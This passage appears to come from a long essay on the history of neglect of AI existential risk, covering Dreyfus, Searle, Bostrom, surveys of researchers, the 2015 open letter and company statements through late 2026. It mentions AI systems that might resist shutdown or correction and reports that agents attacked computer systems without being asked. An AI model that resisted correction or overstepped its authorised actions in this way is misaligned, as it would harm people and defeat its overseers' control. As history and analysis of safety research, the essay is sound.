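Philosophers could have studied the consequences of human-level AI when AI researchers did not, because they regularly use thought experiments and don't need laboratories or benchmark scores. But the philosophers best known for writing about AI were arguing about whether machines could think.

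Hubert Dreyfus argued from 1965 onwards that the field's methods could not reproduce the skilled judgement that people use without reflection. If he was right about every possible method, there would be little reason to consider the consequences of human-level AI. John Searle's Chinese Room argument, from 1980, does not imply this. Searle allowed that the room might answer as well as a Chinese speaker, and denied only that anything inside it understood Chinese. A room that good could presumably also write plans for a company or an army, and the plans would work just as well if nothing inside the room understood them.

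When Searle reviewed *Superintelligence* in October 2014, he dismissed the danger because computers have no beliefs, desires or motives of their own. Omohundro's argument doesn't require motives in Searle's sense, just as a chess program can take its opponent's queen without wanting to win. Searle had spent more than thirty years on what computers lack, and he seems to have used the same test to judge what they might do.

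In his 2010 paper, Chalmers observed that since Good's time most discussion of an intelligence explosion had taken place in internet forums, popular books and workshops organised by the Singularity Institute. He suggested that perhaps the speculative flavour of the idea had put academics off, and he thought this a pity because the argument deserved to be taken seriously. The response to his paper is better evidence about the neglect than his suggestion. Chalmers was one of the most prominent living philosophers of mind, and his paper drew many replies within two years. Apparently one person with a strong reputation could overcome the barrier, but few such people had tried.

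Bostrom saw the neglect as part of a wider neglect of existential risks. In 2002 he complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about these risks. In a 2013 article he compared paper counts in the Scopus database and found more papers on dung beetles, and more on *Star Trek*, than on human extinction. The comparison is a little unfair, because dung beetles are easier to study than extinction, and a search for "human extinction" misses papers on nuclear winter or pandemics that never use the phrase.

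If Bostrom's count is roughly right, film robots can't be the whole explanation, because they have nothing to do with extinction by volcano or disease. A simpler reason is that no academic department was responsible for studying extinction. Economists studied automation and wages, and risk analysts preferred hazards with a record of past accidents. A young scholar who wanted to study human extinction would have had trouble finding a supervisor, a journal or a job, even if nobody ridiculed the subject. Bostrom's doctoral work, on a probabilistic argument about how long humanity will last, baffled his advisers, who mostly left him alone.

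### Krueger's explanation and the later surveys

In the early 2010s, the machine learning researcher David Krueger knew the arguments that AI systems might seek power and resist shutdown, but he assumed that other researchers had good reasons for not worrying. After ten years in the field, he concluded in *Facing AI extinction* (2023) that the main reasons were "cultural and historical". Several waves of hype had come to nothing, so by 2012 most researchers had narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks and stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction, though in Krueger's experience the researchers themselves often did not know the arguments.

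He at first assumed that his colleagues were silent about the danger because they had considered it and rejected it. Some of them may have assumed the same about everyone else, and in this way a profession can come to trust a judgement that hardly any of its members have made.

Krueger was recalling his own experience, and nobody surveyed researchers' knowledge of the arguments before 2014. Later surveys offer only an indirect test, because the subject was far better known by then. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) got replies from 111 people, about one in ten of those he approached. Most were academics, and roughly a tenth were AI safety researchers, many of them from a fellowship that Field had attended. He asked how well they knew terms from safety research and from ordinary machine learning.

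| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Omohundro's point that machines with different goals have the same reasons to protect themselves | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Yudkowsky's proposal to do what people would want if they were wiser | 77% |
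| Logistic regression | A standard way to predict yes-or-no outcomes | 2% |
| Markov random fields | A way to model how neighbouring variables, such as pixels, depend on one another | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the program with the lowest average error on the training examples | 43% |

Only 21 per cent of Field's respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. If so few knew the term in the 2020s, few researchers can have known it in 2010, two years after Omohundro's paper. But people can know an idea without knowing its name. Empirical risk minimisation was also unfamiliar to 43 per cent of respondents, many of whom had presumably been minimising average errors for years. And 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to Omohundro's conclusion.

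Field thinks that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. The correlation also may not mean that knowledge causes worry, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

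His survey also included a small experiment in which each participant read a short, randomly chosen passage from Russell's essay on Rutherford, Joy's article, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news story about AI. Participants became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the arguments should have had more effect than the news story. The experiment was a weak test, since each passage took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people got that far, so the result doesn't refute Krueger, but it doesn't support him either. One participant dismissed predicting progress from rapid growth in computing as the same kind of thinking as Kurzweil's books, which suggests that the association with futurism lasted beyond 2014.

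Vael Gates's interviews fit Krueger's account better. In 2022 Gates put the arguments for existential risk to about 100 AI researchers and asked for their reactions. According to Field, who used transcripts of 42 of these conversations to choose the objections for his survey, the researchers preferred material by other machine learning researchers, with more technical detail and less philosophy. Philosophers, futurists and self-taught outsiders did most of the writing on these risks before 2014, so even researchers who came across the arguments were unlikely to find them presented the way they preferred.

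In a survey from the same year, Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing for their own opinions on disputed questions and for predictions of their colleagues' answers. The respondents split almost evenly on the importance of artificial general intelligence. They greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that benchmarks were useful and that ever larger programs could solve real problems. People can therefore keep up a practice that many of them privately doubt, because each thinks the others believe in it. Silence about human-level AI before 2014 may have lasted for the same reason. Russell's report of private worries suggests this, but no survey from the time can confirm it.

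### Whether the outsiders had earned the distrust

A sceptical academic in 2010 could have defended the boundary between AI research and futurism on grounds other than fashion. The people who warned of superintelligence had published little peer-reviewed work, had no experiments, and argued mostly from definitions and analogies. They knew one another well, read the same blogs and often funded one another's work. Many of them also longed for the technology they called dangerous. People with such strong hopes and fears may be right, but outsiders have good reason to ask them for better evidence than usual, and this group could not supply it.

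The group's closeness matters because agreement among friends is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. If each pair of opinions in a group of *n* people has a correlation of *r*, the group's average is only as informative as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent opinions. About twenty people worked on the problem in 2014. If their opinions had a correlation of one half, the formula gives 1.9, so a sceptic could fairly have treated the whole movement as about two independent opinions.

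The same formula applies to the sceptics. With the same correlation, 7,000 AI researchers who had trained in the same departments and heard the same jokes about Kurzweil would also amount to about two independent opinions. The correlation of one half is a guess in both cases, but the calculation shows that neither side could settle the matter by counting how many people agreed with it, and that somebody had to examine the arguments.

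The fullest study of the community, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024), describes it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. The study examines four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. In its account, these activities both recruit people and produce claims. A student might join a university club, read *Superintelligence*, take career advice on a forum, and then join a company and judge its safety work by papers posted on the same forum. The student never has to convince anyone who doubts the premises. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, draws on the study to warn against relying heavily on trust and reputation, and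 recommends publishing research in a form that outsiders can check and challenge.

Ahmed and colleagues studied a movement that had far more money than in 2010, so their findings apply only partly to the earlier period, but the movement's insular habits were certainly older. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, these researchers built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's baggage but perhaps lost them some of its strengths. They had limited choice, because no department or major conference was seeking their work. Academics' distrust kept them out of academia, and their isolation then gave academics more reason to distrust them.

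Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a harsher criticism in 2024. They asked why anyone wants to build artificial general intelligence at all, and traced the goal through transhumanism to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century. They coined the name "TESCREAL" for seven connected ideologies, including transhumanism, rationalism (the movement that grew around Yudkowsky's writing) and effective altruism, which tries to use evidence to do the most good. According to Jaiswal's summary of their case in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), the ideologies share origins and members, promise either paradise or apocalypse, and keep the eugenicists' preoccupation with intelligence. Gebru and Torres conclude that talk of existential risk helps companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while avoiding responsibility for the harm their products already do.

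The Extropian group shows that the personal connections are real. But Wiener published his warning in 1960, decades before that group existed, and the warning doesn't depend on a wish to live forever or to improve the human stock. Readers can use an argument's history to judge how suspicious to be of the people who repeat it, but they still have to check whether the argument is sound. The accusation about companies also applies poorly to the period before 2014, when two small institutes received almost all the money.

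Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, grants that the label has some use, because people in Silicon Valley who disagree strongly about AI often share assumptions they no longer notice, just as rival American parties both take elections for granted. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs it groups together as holding all of them, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, since whether people put AI or climate change first depends on whether they expect AI to threaten human survival within thirty years.

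Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on ancestry. In the abstract of their paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, they write that engineers can test a system built for a specific application, but nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. Yudkowsky also thinks nobody yet knows how to build such a machine safely. Brennan says that Yudkowsky and Torres both want AI research to stop.

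## What changed between 2012 and 2015

Attention to the consequences of human-level AI rose between 2012 and 2015. Four developments that could explain the rise happened in the same period, so the order of events is the best available test of why researchers had neglected the subject. If they neglected it mainly because they thought human-level AI was remote, attention should have risen once the technology improved faster than they expected. If they feared for their reputations, it should have risen after people they respected spoke up. If the subject simply earned them nothing, they should have taken it up when somebody offered money for it. If the failed predictions of the 1960s still made them cautious, commercial success should have made them bolder.

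### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest by a wide margin; Cambridge academics announce a centre on existential risk |
| About 2013 | Stuart Russell becomes preoccupied with what would follow from success |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| 1 May 2014 | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek publish their newspaper article |
| July 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
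| August 2014 | Elon Musk recommends the book and warns about AI on Twitter |
| Early January 2015 | Researchers and their critics meet in Puerto Rico |
| 12 January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter from the meeting |
| January 2015 | Musk pledges $10 million for research |
| December 2015 | Musk, Sam Altman and others found OpenAI |

DeepMind was a London company whose founders said openly that they wanted to build general intelligence. When Google bought the company, it agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee how it used the technology, according to press reports at the time. Google did not publish the names of the board's members, so outsiders could not tell what the board did, if anything.

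Bostrom had started writing long before these changes. Khatchadourian reports that when the AAAI panel met at Asilomar in 2009, Bostrom was working on a broad book about existential risks. The chapter on AI kept growing until he moved it into a separate file. Deep learning therefore can't have prompted him to write *Superintelligence*, though it may explain the book's high sales.

The book gave critics something substantial to attack. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, an academic review, notes that earlier writing on the subject had mostly appeared in conference papers, wide-ranging edited collections and books by journalists. Bostrom had described the speed of an intelligence explosion as a ratio:

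rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

A system's rate of improvement can be modelled as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that people or machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a machine takes over the work of improving itself, optimisation power grows as the machine improves, and progress could become very fast.

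Three critics had replied by the end of January 2015. Robin Hanson still doubted that one project could outrun the rest, arguing that intelligence consists of many separate skills and that there is no single place to improve it. Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve faster, which casts doubt on the assumption that more effort would speed up AI progress. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suspected that AI would become harder to improve, because research might one day hit a wall of rapidly increasing complexity.

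Elon Musk's recommendation of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* reached many more people than a review in an academic journal could. Musk wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates also recommended the book, and asked during a talk in China how anyone could fail to see that AI was a huge challenge.

Max Tegmark's closed meeting in Puerto Rico brought together AI researchers, legal scholars and people who already worked on AI safety. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that these groups were not usually in the same room, and that somebody had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. The Asilomar meeting had ended in scepticism about whether the exercise was worthwhile, but many prominent researchers left Puerto Rico willing to sign a letter calling for more research.

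### Why researchers said they had changed their minds

Bart Selman, who co-chaired the AAAI panel, recalls in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, that the general view in 2008–09 favoured careful study without much urgency. The warnings came from outside the field, and researchers thought they were alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. By the time of the slides, he saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction of AI researchers", because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

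His main explanation was that machines were finally starting to see and hear. For fifty years researchers had developed methods of reasoning, planning and search on the assumption that some other system would supply information about the machine's surroundings, but usually none could. Even Stanley, Stanford's driverless car of 2005, drove "blind", as he put it. When perception began to work, researchers could connect it to the many methods they already had.

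Better perception could make a robot much more reliable even if its planning program stayed the same. Suppose a household robot must identify ten objects correctly before its plan will work. If it identifies each one correctly 75 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right in about 6 attempts out of 100. At 95 per cent, it gets all ten right in about 60. Only the second robot would be useful, and it would still fail about 40 times in 100. Image classifiers improved from roughly the lower accuracy to the higher one between 2011 and 2015, on the ImageNet contest's fairly lenient measure.

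Selman also mentions computing power, data from large numbers of ordinary people, and unprecedented commercial interest from Google, Facebook and Baidu. The core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s and had mainly lacked faster computers and more data. Few people had predicted that these would be enough, and many researchers had abandoned neural networks. If researchers had failed to foresee this advance, they had less reason to trust their sense that the next one was far away.

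Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University told Khatchadourian that how far off human-level AI was depended on how the brain works. If the brain is a collection of a million separate tricks, he thought, human-level AI is very distant. But if it relies on something like twenty-three general mechanisms, researchers might already have several of them, and computer vision had turned out not to need a million tricks. He no longer felt that there were gaping holes in what the field knew, as he had twenty-five years earlier.

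Selman did not think the problem had been solved. His slides include the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam", which he credits to Oren Etzioni. A reader knows at once that the table was made of Styrofoam, but a program needs some knowledge of materials to work this out. Selman also did not think researchers agreed on what to do. He suggested that they might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, which already existed.

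His account supports the view that researchers had neglected the consequences of human-level AI mainly because it seemed remote. He doesn't mention Hawking, Musk or Bostrom among the reasons for the change. But this is one man's impression, with no count to support "a good fraction", and scientists may prefer to say that evidence changed their minds even when the opinions of famous people also influenced them.

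Russell's change in focus is harder to date. His 1995 textbook had already raised the question of what would happen if AI succeeded, but according to a 2023 profile in Time, he spent the first half of his career advancing AI and became preoccupied with the question "about a decade ago". In 2013, an email from Human Rights Watch led him to become a prominent advocate of a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but the profile does not say that the email prompted his concern about superintelligence.

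He told Khatchadourian that almost all his contemporaries had seen progress they did not expect. He cited a video of a four-legged robot that quickly regained its balance after one of its designers tried to kick it over. Walking had seemed a very difficult problem, he said, and people made slow, incremental progress on it until "all of a sudden" it was done.

If Russell turned to the subject in about 2013, he did so before the May 2014 newspaper article, *Superintelligence* and Musk's grants. He helped to write the article, so he can't have been following Hawking's lead. This is good evidence that neither celebrity nor money persuaded one of the most important converts, though Russell already had a secure position and a famous textbook, and was less exposed to either pressure than most of his colleagues.

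### What the open letter asked for

The letter was only four paragraphs long. A longer document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016), describes the research that the letter's signatories supported. Some of it concerned employment, privacy, autonomous weapons and the law. The computer science fell under four headings, each covering research problems about both existing systems and far more capable ones.

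| Heading | Question | Existing systems | Far more capable systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Prove that software in a driverless car meets its specification | Prove that a system will stay safe after it modifies itself |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Find specifications that produce unwanted behaviour | Let machines learn people's values by observing what they do |
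| Security | Can unauthorised people manipulate it? | Protect AI systems from attack | Build secure "containers" for systems that may behave badly |
| Control | I built it wrong; can I fix it? | Pass control smoothly between a car and its driver | Design systems that don't resist correction or shutdown |

The difference between the first two headings is easiest to see in a proof. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour will satisfy requirements ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system may still be harmful, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong set of requirements.

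Russell and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can follow this instruction by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. Researchers can't use a proof to catch the mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of what people want from a clean floor, let alone from a superintelligent machine. Wiener had made much the same point with his example of a bottle factory, but the letter's supporters gave researchers a category for the problem and several technical approaches to try.

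Some of the long-term problems had answers that a reviewer could check. Suppose a machine designs its own successor and tries to prove that the successor is safe. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency, so the machine can't use the obvious method to prove that a successor with the same reasoning powers is reliable. A mathematician could work on this problem without estimating when anyone would build such a machine.

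The letter's supporters also tried to avoid the argument about dates. They compared safety research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely, and said that the chance of building human-level AI needed only to be non-negligible. This argument assumes that the expected loss the research would prevent is greater than its cost. If the research costs $10 million and would remove 1 per cent of the risk of a trillion-dollar disaster, the probability of that disaster has to exceed one in a thousand.

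The insurance argument is easy to accept for someone who thinks the research will help even a little. But Andrew Ng said he did not know how to work on the problem productively, which amounts to saying that the research would help almost not at all. If so, the argument fails, however large the possible loss.

Over 150 people signed the letter at first, and the total later passed 8,000. They included researchers who believed superintelligence was an existential risk and others, such as Etzioni, who thought one-sided media coverage was giving the field a bad name. The letter is therefore better evidence that researchers now considered the subject respectable than that they were worried about it. Some people still called the agenda "anti-AI", a label that Russell and colleagues vigorously disputed.

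### How well each cause fits

Technical progress came before the increase in attention, as we would expect if researchers had neglected the consequences of human-level AI mainly because it seemed remote. Selman and Russell both mention this progress, and the newspaper article also mentioned self-driving cars and a computer's win on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* But the number of papers on AI ethics and the amount of newspaper coverage of AI were already rising before 2012, and Cambridge academics must have started planning their centre before they could have taken in the news about AlexNet.

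The reactions of deep learning researchers also fit this explanation poorly. If progress had made the danger seem close, the people who knew most about that progress should have been among the first to worry. Yet Ng and Yann LeCun both worked on deep learning and remained unworried, and Bengio was sceptical about superintelligence in January 2015. Russell and Selman, who were worried, had made their names in other parts of AI. Experts who build a system every day may be more aware of its limits, while researchers in other areas mainly notice that it suddenly works.

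Endorsements may help explain the later part of the sequence, because they can make it safer for researchers to voice worries they had kept private. Khatchadourian describes how the people discussing the danger were no longer just former Extropians and now included people with credentials, such as the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had once placed Vinge and Kurzweil on the visionary fringe. When Musk offered his grants, researchers applied for the money instead of mocking him.

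Money arrived too late to explain the book or the open letter, but it better explains what happened next. Musk's pledge was nearly six times what Farquhar thought the specialist organisations had spent in 2014. Not all of it went to newcomers, since Brundage reports that $1.5 million was for a centre led by Bostrom, whose institute helped to evaluate the proposals. But an academic could now get a grant for work on AI safety without joining one of the old institutes.

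Commercial success is the hardest explanation to test. Google had used AI in its search engine for years without making researchers any more willing to discuss human-level machines. It then paid a high price for DeepMind, a company whose stated goal was general intelligence, and this probably did more to make that goal respectable again than another profitable narrow program would have. The 1980s are a partial precedent, since Minsky, Solomonoff, Schwartz and Moravec all wrote about very capable machines between 1984 and 1988, when the market for expert systems was booming.

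Earlier episodes offer another comparison, though the entries in this table involve some judgement.

| Episode | Visible progress in AI | Eminent person warns | New money for work on consequences | Lasting research programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener's lecture, 1959–60 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Expert systems boom, 1980s | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Joy's article, 2000 | Some | Yes | Hardly any | No |
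| Deep learning, 2012–15 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Progress in AI had coincided with a warning from an eminent person before, without leading to much research. Those earlier episodes lacked money, which suggests that rewards mattered more than the order of events in 2012–15 implies. But five cases are too few to settle this, and the earlier episodes differed in other ways. Progress after 2012 was broader than Samuel's checkers program or Deep Blue, and several eminent people gave warnings in quick succession instead of just one.

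The causes can't really be separated in these years, since one event often counts as evidence for several of them. Google's purchase of DeepMind was a response to technical progress, a commercial success and a large reward for people who pursued general AI. Musk was both a famous endorser and the main new donor. Most likely, progress first made some researchers reconsider, respected outsiders made it easier for them to say so, and money then let younger people work on the problem. Bostrom enjoyed the attention but found it strange. He told Khatchadourian he was not sure whether it was "less abnormal" than the long years when nobody seemed interested.

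### Whether concern helped to start the race

Some of the people who funded work on the consequences of general AI also funded attempts to build it. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two of DeepMind's founders, met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Institute's annual conference in 2010. Thiel had given the institute money, and he became one of DeepMind's first backers. Musk, who later funded research on safety, also invested in DeepMind.

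Altman and Musk then helped found OpenAI, partly because they didn't want Google to control the technology alone. Its backers pledged $1 billion, a hundred times Musk's grant for safety research, but eventually paid in much less. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the personal connections he described were real.

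If this account is right, people who tried to warn about superintelligence also promoted it to ambitious engineers and investors. A reader persuaded by Bostrom that superintelligence would be the most powerful technology in history could conclude that nobody should build it yet, or that somebody responsible should build it first.

Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he co-founded its competitor Anthropic, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he joined the field in 2014 because its progress convinced him that AI could speed up medical research. He soon began to worry about the risks and asked himself whether he should work on AI at all. He concluded that the danger depends on how carefully people build the systems.

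Amodei argues that a careful company can improve its competitors through what he calls a "race to the top". When Anthropic hires someone who chose it because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This works best for a company that is ahead, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

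The critic thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy induces other companies to run two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. If even the best practices in the first race are badly inadequate, that race doesn't make up for the second. The critic also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company doesn't need to lead because it can influence its competitors from second place.

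Russell told Time that the important question is whether general-purpose AI or a way to make it safe comes first. By that standard, concern about AI did good if it brought safety forward by more years than it brought general AI forward, though nobody can measure either number. Other companies might well have pursued general AI without encouragement from Bostrom or Yudkowsky, because deep learning was profitable and Google had the money to continue. The attention probably influenced who founded the leading laboratories and what they said about risk more than whether such laboratories would exist, but it could easily have brought the race forward by a few years.

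Both sides of this argument would have puzzled most AI researchers in 2009, because both assume that somebody is trying to build superintelligence. The two sides disagree about whether a safety-minded company should help.

### Attention in late 2026

General AI is now an official aim of the largest AI companies. Legg is Chief AGI Scientist at Google DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, runs a company called Safe Superintelligence. Legg, Sutskever, Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI all signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies published in July.

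The signatories say the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting AI. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the most advanced work. Fewer than twenty people worked on the consequences of superintelligence in 2014, but that figure isn't comparable to the number of signatories, since signing a statement takes a minute and people who sign may still work on making AI more capable.

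On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling for companies to improve their systems more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its next generation and that a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories, democratic governments and companies to coordinate their pace, and governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

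In the same essay, Amodei explains why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when more than 30,000 people signed a letter calling for one. Systems then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so he thought researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares studying those systems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His reasoning is close to Ng's objection that nobody knew how to work on the problem productively. Amodei thinks that reasoning no longer applies because current systems show so much of what can go wrong.

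Both companies returned to the subject on 30 November. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Amodei suggested a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

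Of the four causes, the belief that the question can wait has weakened most, at least inside these companies. They also no longer seem embarrassed by past failed predictions. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November was the largest in history, and executives now discuss superintelligence publicly as part of business planning.

The stigma survives in a milder form. In January, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that some of the people who warned about AI in 2023 and 2024 had used off-putting language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and had demanded extreme action without enough evidence. Etzioni and Lanier had used similar comparisons to dismiss the whole subject, whereas Amodei uses them to distinguish his own warnings from other people's. He still complains in his September essay that people accuse him of "doomerism" too.

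Incentives still strongly discourage caution, though they now come more from competition between companies than from benchmarks and academic promotion. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

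Martin warns in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that these competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. A law that applied to every company would reduce the disadvantage of being cautious, but the companies' motives for requesting one are open to suspicion. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can afford the cost of such rules and small companies can't. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) notes that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.
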